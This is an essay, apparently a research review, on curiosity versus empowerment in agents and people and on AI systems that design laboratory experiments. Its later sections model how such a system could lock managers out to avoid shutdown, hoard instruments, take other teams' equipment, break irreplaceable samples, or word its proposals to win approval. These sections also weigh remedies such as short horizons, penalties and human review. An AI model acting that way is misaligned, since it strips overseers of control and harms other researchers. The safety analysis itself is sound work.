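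Discoveries per death is a reasonable score for an agent that can start again. After each death, the agent in the first simulation went back to the grid with its knowledge intact, so it lost only a little time. For an agent with one life, we would need to know how much it discovers before its first death. An agent that rushes across the ice could have the highest total after 10,000 steps and still do badly by that measure.

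### A world where starvation is final

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares three kinds of agent in a grid of 25 squares, with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy. An agent can hold up to 30 units and gains 15 when it finds food. An agent that runs out dies and can never move again. In the main version, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it.

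The maximum occupancy agent values variety in its future actions. In these simulations, its reward at each step was higher the more evenly it spread its choices over the available moves, and a dead agent received none. This measure is closer to counting moves than to empowerment, because it counts two moves separately even if they have the same result. The active inference agent prefers not to run out of energy and to be in places where its observations are reliable. The third agent maximized its empowerment five steps ahead.

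The maximum occupancy agent wandered while it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. It crossed between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The active inference agent's behavior depended on how strictly it followed its best plan. At the strictest setting, it spent 99.8% of its time on one food source and lived for an average of 4,883 steps. At the loosest, it used both sources but lived for only 539. At the setting where it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent, it crossed between the sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps.

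If Θ is whether each source has food at each step, the maximum occupancy agent was not the most curious. It explored more of the grid than an agent that stays on one source, but learned much less about the food. The agent that stays gains 0.722 bits at every step, because there is always a 20% chance that the source has changed. An agent that walks back and forth between the two sources, which are eight moves apart, gains about one bit per crossing, or 0.125 bits per step. The maximum occupancy agent spent 26% of its time on food, so it can't have gained more than 0.26 bits per step.

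The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but its horizon of five steps was too short to take into account a source eight steps away. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that an agent that tries to keep its options open will stay near one source. A horizon of ten steps would have been long enough, but the program would have had to consider almost ten million sequences of actions.

Even in this experiment, some of the active inference agent's caution came from the researchers, who had to choose its penalty for dying. With no penalty, and when it followed its plans loosely, the agent ranked being nearly starved above being full. With a penalty of 1,382, which matched its specified preference against running out of energy, it lived far longer but ventured out much less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100, which let the agent both survive and explore. The agents also knew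 all the probabilities in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would find out that starvation is final.

### Children and adults in an open world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, examined whether people explore to learn or to gain control. They analyzed how 26 children and 24 adults played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players can collect wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight. Participants watched a short video about the controls and had up to 20 minutes to play, with no goals or score given.

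Lidayan and colleagues compared how many of the game's achievements each player unlocked with the player's entropy, meaning the variety of situations they had been in, and with versions of information gain and empowerment. People with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements, while information gain had no consistent relation to the number unlocked. An earlier version of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), reported that the measures consistently correlated with success in both people and agents.

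The study may have found no relation with information gain because of how it measured information gain. The measure counts how often a player has tried an action in a given situation, so it measures novelty. A player who tries seven different buttons once each gets 1 bit per try, even if none of them does anything, while one who tries the same button seven times gets 3 bits in total, or 0.43 per try. Lidayan and colleagues themselves point out that players can score highly by trying many actions that have no effect.

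Their measure of empowerment also differs from a measure of open options. They used each player's own record of the game to calculate how much the player's actions affected the next situation, then added up the results for every situation. They treated the outcomes of untried actions as unpredictable. The total therefore rises as a player discovers more ways to affect the world, and it doesn't fall when the player loses them. For example, a player who builds a pickaxe and then dies loses the pickaxe, but the total stays the same. New tools also count as new situations, so some of the correlation between empowerment and achievements comes from how the two were measured.

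The trained agents' scores for empowerment and variety revealed little about their aims. One agent was rewarded for novelty and another for staying alive and unlocking achievements, yet they reached similar levels of empowerment, which neither was rewarded for. A third agent, rewarded for visiting varied situations, ended up with less variety than either of them.

The people may have been pursuing ordinary goals. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyze, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is very small, but a child who wants meat has a reason to learn and to seek control, even without valuing either for its own sake.

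Death in Crafter has the opposite effect from death in Breakout. The player starts again without tools in a new, randomly generated world, so dying removes options but provides something new to see. One player suggested finding out "what happens when i die".

### Choosing what to test

Two other studies gave people simpler tasks, where it is clearer what they could learn. In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025), Dai and Gopnik first asked 40 adults to combine objects in a virtual pot and work out the hidden rule for which pairs produced a new object. People preferred combinations that scored higher on empowerment and, to a smaller extent, on information gain. Only empowerment predicted how well they later answered questions about the rule. However, this experiment too used novelty as its measure of information gain.

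The second experiment used the actual expected fall in uncertainty. Another 40 adults designed objects by choosing features such as color, shape and texture, and tried to work out which features set off a detector. The right combination set it off 80% of the time, and a wrong one 20%. Dai and Gopnik calculated how a one-standard-deviation rise in each measure changed the odds that people would choose a test and the odds that they would later identify a feature correctly.

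| Measure | Odds of choosing the test | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | × 1.36 | × 1.66 |
| Empowerment | × 1.56 | × 2.10 |

No two measures in this experiment had a correlation above 0.12, so tests that were good for learning were not generally the ones that offered the most control. This is the clearest sign in the human studies that pursuing learning and pursuing control can lead to different choices. People seemed to respond to both learning and control, and were especially likely to choose tests that scored well on both. But they could earn a bonus for good performance, so they may have wanted control only because it helped them find the answer.

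Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety. They showed 80 children and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Every slot in the first machine produced the same size of star, bigger slots in the second produced bigger stars, and the third produced stars of random size. If we count the choice among three slots as the action, only the second machine offers any empowerment, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

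75% of adults and 49% of children said they would keep the machine with matching slots for work, to make new things. 59% of adults and 31% of children said they would keep it to play with, and both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

The answers about work show that people understand what control is good for. Someone who has to make particular things needs a machine that will make them, whether or not they value control itself. The answers about play are harder to interpret. People who thought the random machine might have a hidden pattern could have wanted to find it. Those who were sure it was random had nothing to learn from its next star, so they must have liked the variety or the surprise. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, but also that their answers may have just been noisier.

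Older studies of babies, which Yiu and colleagues review, come closer to showing that babies value control for its own sake. Babies learned to turn their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on lights. They kept doing it after they had stopped watching the result, apart from a brief glance to check that it had worked. An agent that only wanted to learn would have lost interest once it knew what the pillow did. But habit could also explain why the babies continued, and the glances suggest that they weren't completely sure it would work.

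### What the correlations can show

Yiu and colleagues argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily gives an agent more empowerment, and that seeking empowerment leads to a more accurate model. Their results fit this view, but experiments in which failure has only minor consequences can't show whether an agent would give up one for the other.

Suppose the robot in the building can try again for the key on the ledge. It still has a 60% chance of falling, but a technician now repairs it after each fall and puts it back at the start with its memory intact. It needs 2.5 attempts on average to get the key. The robot that wants to learn still goes for the key. The robot that wants options used to stay where it was, but now it makes the same choice for a different reason. A fall would lose it only some time, and the key would raise its empowerment from 2 bits to 4.3.

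A high correlation can also hide the choices that matter most. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices, half of which score high for learning and half low. Their scores for keeping options open match their learning scores in 99 cases and are opposite in one, when the agent saws the only bone. The correlation is still about 0.98. The low correlation Dai and Gopnik found shows that the measures differ, but nobody in their task had to give up later options to run a test.

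To tell the two aims apart, researchers would need a choice in which learning permanently removes options. They would have to state Θ in advance, calculate information gain from the agent's beliefs instead of from novelty or prediction error, and measure both aims over the same horizon. They would also have to avoid rewarding later performance, because that would make both knowledge and control useful for earning the reward. Agents usually need many games to train, but each game could have new unknowns, and nothing after a loss should count toward the reward for that game.

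For example, a player could stand in a hall with eight open doors and a map showing everything in the rooms behind them. A sealed box contains one of eight equally likely symbols. Opening it reveals the symbol, which is worth 3 bits, but locks every door, which costs 3 bits of options. Changing one detail at a time would show which aim the player has:

| Version of the game | Player who wants to learn | Player who wants options |
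|---|---|---|
| The doors lock for the rest of the game | Opens the box | Leaves it shut |
| The doors lock, but the player has already seen the symbol | Doesn't care | Leaves it shut |
| The doors lock, and each room has an unread card | Reads the cards, then opens the box | Leaves it shut |
| The doors unlock again one step later | Opens the box | Hardly cares |

In most of the experiments with trained agents and people, lost options could be regained, as in the version where the doors unlock again. Losses were permanent in the food grid, but the agents there didn't have to give up any options to learn.

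## What this means for AI systems that design experiments

Unlike a video game, a laboratory can't be reset. If an AI system uses up the only sample of a material, nobody can test that sample again, and if its managers switch the system off, it may never run another experiment. Engineers who build such a system therefore have to decide how much weight it should give to later experiments when it chooses the next one.

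### A scientist that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI system that would help with science without acting in the world. They argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Their Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only through its answers. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. If two theories were equally probable and only one implied that a drug was poisonous, it would put the chance that the drug is poisonous at 50%.

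Such a system could still help people choose experiments. It would have a probability for each theory, so it could calculate an experiment's information gain, taking Θ to be the true theory.

Calculating an experiment's information gain exactly would require covering every theory and every possible result, so Bengio and colleagues would train two neural networks to approximate the calculation. The first estimates the information gain of any experiment. It learns from imaginary cases, in which a program picks an experiment, then a theory according to its probability, then a result that the theory predicts. The second network proposes experiments, choosing those with higher estimated gains more often. Another copy of the Scientist AI checks the proposals for danger. People then carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

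### How a goal could get back in

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system like this could become an agent by accident. A user might write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each answer and reports back what happened. Together, the program and the system would form an agent, even though the system only answers questions.

A goal could also come from training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil player who has to predict the result of a World Cup match. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Similarly, a system trained to be accurate over the long run might learn to give answers that make the world more predictable.

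Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information. The idealized knowledge seeker would gain nothing lasting from faked data, but a real system would rely on an estimate of information gain, so it might favor an experiment that only looks informative. They suggest ruling out such experiments and having the system reason as if its own computations were outside the world it is studying.

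*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for the part that answers questions, which it calls the Predictor. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training depends on what happens after it gives an answer, a property the paper calls consequence-invariance. New results can go into a larger dataset for a later training run, but the current run gives the Predictor no credit for influencing them.

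The paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is probably tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated mistakes. But it acknowledges that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice, so we can't use the theorem to work out how safe a particular system is.

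The proof also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the nonprofit is researching such agents. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told Fortune (2026) in January that he was very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make a stronger claim. They write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right, and that users have no way to give it one. The lack of drive fits the 2025 proposal, because a system can estimate what an experiment would reveal without preferring that anyone run it. But the claim about users is true only of the system by itself. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks the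 system which experiment would best separate the two theories and has a robot run it. The laboratory as a whole would then behave as if it were curious, though the drive would be in the user's program.

### Three designs

The 2025 proposal uses information gain in two ways. Its first network scores experiments that people suggest, and its second proposes the next experiment. A third design plans and runs a whole series of experiments to learn as much as possible in total.

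| Design | Who acts | How far ahead gains count | Does the system's continued access affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one experiment | People choose it and run it | One experiment | No |
| Proposes the next experiment | People or a robot run it | One experiment | No |
| Plans and runs a campaign | The system | The whole campaign | Yes |

The second design is easy to find in current work. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026) describes a planned platform for discovering materials, some of them for medical use. The platform would score every possible next experiment and recommend the highest-scoring one that passes its rules on access, safety and ethics. A human expert could accept the recommendation, override it or ask for more evidence, and the platform would record the decision.

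A laboratory can run by itself and still follow the second design. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyzes experiments within a set domain. This definition doesn't say how far ahead the laboratory plans. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for such laboratories that looks only one experiment ahead:

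Score = expected usefulness + η × information gain − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ set how much each term matters. A robot that used this rule for a thousand experiments would do much of the work without human help, but it would never choose an experiment because of what a later one might reveal.

Other systems give more of the scientific work to AI. In *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026), a language model guides the search for hypotheses that explain what an autonomous microscope finds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. These systems are closer to the third design, and would fully match it if they chose each experiment for its contribution to the total.

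### Where a motive for control enters

Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory for up to 50 weeks. It can do one experiment a week, and each is worth 1 bit. At the end of every week, there is a 2% chance that the managers end the project for good. The system's expected total is the sum over all weeks of:

Chance that it is still running × information gain that week

If the system just does its experiments, it can expect 31.8 bits. If it could spend the first week locking the managers out of the control software, it would learn nothing that week but would then be guaranteed 49 bits. A system that chose only by total information would lock them out.

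The motive comes from the first factor, the chance that the system is still running. If a system counts only this week's gain, an experiment is worth 1 bit and a lockout is worth nothing, so it does the experiment. If Hayashi and Takahashi's warning about a purely curious AI scientist came true, it would probably be in the third design.

Even if a system has a motive to lock people out, it can't do so without access to the control software. But proposing one experiment at a time isn't enough to make the second design safe. If engineers trained it by rewarding the total information a laboratory gained over 50 weeks, it might learn to propose experiments that made people less likely to end the project. Consequence-invariance would forbid this kind of training.

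An incentive to run destructive tests can arise earlier, in any of the three designs. Even if the system only scores experiments, a person who always runs the highest-scoring one will make the greedy learner's mistake of sawing the bone before scanning it.

### What a short horizon does

Bengio and colleagues mention short horizons as one way to make agents safer. In the laboratory, a lockout increases the expected information only if the system plans at least 11 weeks ahead. Over 11 weeks, the expected gain is 10 bits with the lockout and 9.96 without it. Over 10 weeks, it is 9 bits with the lockout and 9.1 without it, so a system with that horizon leaves the managers in control.

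Now suppose the laboratory also has the only sample of a rare alloy. The system can break it in a one-week test worth 3 bits. Alternatively, an instrument can image the sample in the background while other work continues, which takes 20 weeks and yields 10 bits at the end. The sample has to stay whole until then, but the system can break it afterward. If we assume the system slightly prefers early results to late ones, its horizon has these effects:

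| Horizon | What happens to the managers | What happens to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | They stay in control | The system breaks it before imaging is finished |
| 15 weeks | The system locks them out | The system breaks it before imaging is finished |
| 25 weeks | The system locks them out | The system images it first, then breaks it |

No horizon avoids both mistakes here, because a system that looks far enough ahead to wait for the images also looks far enough ahead to gain from a lockout. If imaging took only three weeks, any horizon from three to seven weeks would avoid both. The upper limit would then be lower than ten weeks because the system would have more to lose if the managers stopped it early.

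Even a very short horizon doesn't remove every incentive for control. If taking another team's microscope would let the system learn 2 bits this week instead of 1, the system has an incentive to take the microscope now.

The advice to treat the system's computations as outside the world suggests another remedy. The system could plan all 50 weeks but assume that its chance of being stopped stays the same whatever it does. A lockout would then only waste a week, reducing the expected total from 31.8 bits to 30.8. The system would still wait for the images, because they would arrive within the 50 weeks.

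This avoids both mistakes, at least in theory. But the system would also gain nothing from harmless ways of staying in operation, such as repairing its backup power supply, so people would have to do that work. It would still benefit from taking the other team's microscope, because that would increase how much information it gains each week, not just its chance of staying in operation.

### Setting a price on what can't be undone

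The rule in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* subtracts cost and risk from the score. A laboratory could use these terms to penalize irreversible effects. Chemists have tried a milder version. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes a program that considers stock levels and purchasing limits when it chooses chemical reactions, though its developers tested it on existing data, not in a working laboratory.

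Suppose the system has a 10-week horizon and incurs a fixed penalty for breaking the alloy sample. An ordinary experiment yields 1 bit of information and the breaking test yields 3, so any penalty above 2 bits keeps the system from breaking the sample. But the penalty would still apply after the images were finished, when the laboratory had nothing more to learn from the intact sample. The system would therefore never run the test or get its results.

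A better penalty for breaking the sample would equal the information the laboratory could still get from the intact sample but not from the broken one. That is 10 bits before the imaging and zero afterward. Calculating this requires looking further ahead than the system does. People can do that for one rare sample, but it would be a lot of work for a freezer holding thousands of samples.

A penalty is a poor way to prevent a lockout. Over 50 weeks, the lockout gains the system 17.2 bits, so a penalty of 20 bits would deter it. Over 100 weeks, it would gain 55.6 bits, and the same penalty would be too small. It is safer to forbid the action completely, as *AIMBio-Mat* does with experiments outside its permitted set. But the system then learns nothing from forbidden experiments, including any that would have been harmless.

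### Rewarding open options

Engineers could reward the system for keeping its options open instead of penalizing each kind of damage. Suppose it gets one point for each bit it learns and one for each bit of options it has at the end of the week. If the intact alloy sample could be used in any of 16 tests, keeping it whole would earn log₂ 16 = 4 points. Breaking it would earn 3 points for learning but lose those 4, so the system would keep it whole.

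But the same rule rewards the system for holding resources it doesn't need. If it has reserved 16 instruments and could choose any one of them, reserving 16 more doubles its options, which adds one bit. It would rather spend a week making reservations than run an experiment worth 0.8 bits, even if it never used the extra instruments and other researchers were waiting for them. It would also have a new reason to lock out the managers, since it has no options once they stop it.

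Engineers could avoid some of this by penalizing the system for options it destroys, without rewarding it for options it gains. It would then have no reason to reserve the extra instruments. If the penalty also covered other people's options, the system would lose points for keeping them from the instruments or locking the managers out. The system would still break a sample if the gain in learning exceeded the penalty, so someone would have to decide how many bits of learning a lost option was worth.

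### Naming the unknowns in advance

People can also limit how much there is for the system to learn. If they give it a list of unknowns totaling 5 bits, it can expect to learn 4.8 bits over the 50 weeks without a lockout and all 5 with one. A lockout would then gain it only 0.2 bits instead of 17.2, so even a small penalty would deter it. Once it had learned everything on the list, it would have no reason to keep its access.

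A written list also helps people check the system's choices. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) examines whether a laboratory robot chose experiments because they suited the instrument rather than because they would answer the question. People can judge this only if someone has stated the question.

The drawback is that the system ignores anything it wasn't told to look for. If a sample glows unexpectedly while the robot is measuring its melting point, the glow is worth 0 bits. The list can also encourage destruction. If it leaves out everything the images would show, the system loses no bits by breaking the alloy too early, however much the images would have interested the scientists.

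People can revise the list as they go. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a system called BOARS, whose developers put a person in the loop because fixed targets had made autonomous experiments too rigid. But each addition gives a system that plans campaigns more to gain from staying in control.

### Asking a person each time

Human approval works best when the reviewer knows something the system's score leaves out, such as that the alloy sample is the only one. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that using a neural network for research is safe if a competent scientist critically checks its outputs. Worden accepts that a good safety engineer could find many objections to this. One is that the scientist has to recognize the danger.

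Approval also takes time. If an experiment takes an hour and each approval takes a day, a robot that could have run 24 experiments a day runs about one. Reviewers may refuse experiments that would have been safe and informative. The system can then learn only from experiments that people are willing to allow, much as Mentee explores only by letting its mentor act.

Checking experiments one at a time can also miss damage that builds up. If a reviewer allows any test that uses no more than 2% of a sample, 50 approved tests can use all of it. Bengio and colleagues identify the same weakness in their safety check, which compares the risk of releasing each answer with a limit. Many answers could each pass and together cause serious harm. They suggest, among other solutions, a total risk budget that the answers share. For the sample, this would mean tracking how much was left and asking for a new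 decision before it ran low.

If refusals lower the total information that a campaign-planning system gathers, the system also has a reason to describe its experiments in whatever way gets them approved. The reviewer could get a second opinion from a system of the first design, which scores the experiment but gains nothing from its approval. That system would need to estimate both what the experiment would reveal and what it would prevent the laboratory from learning later.
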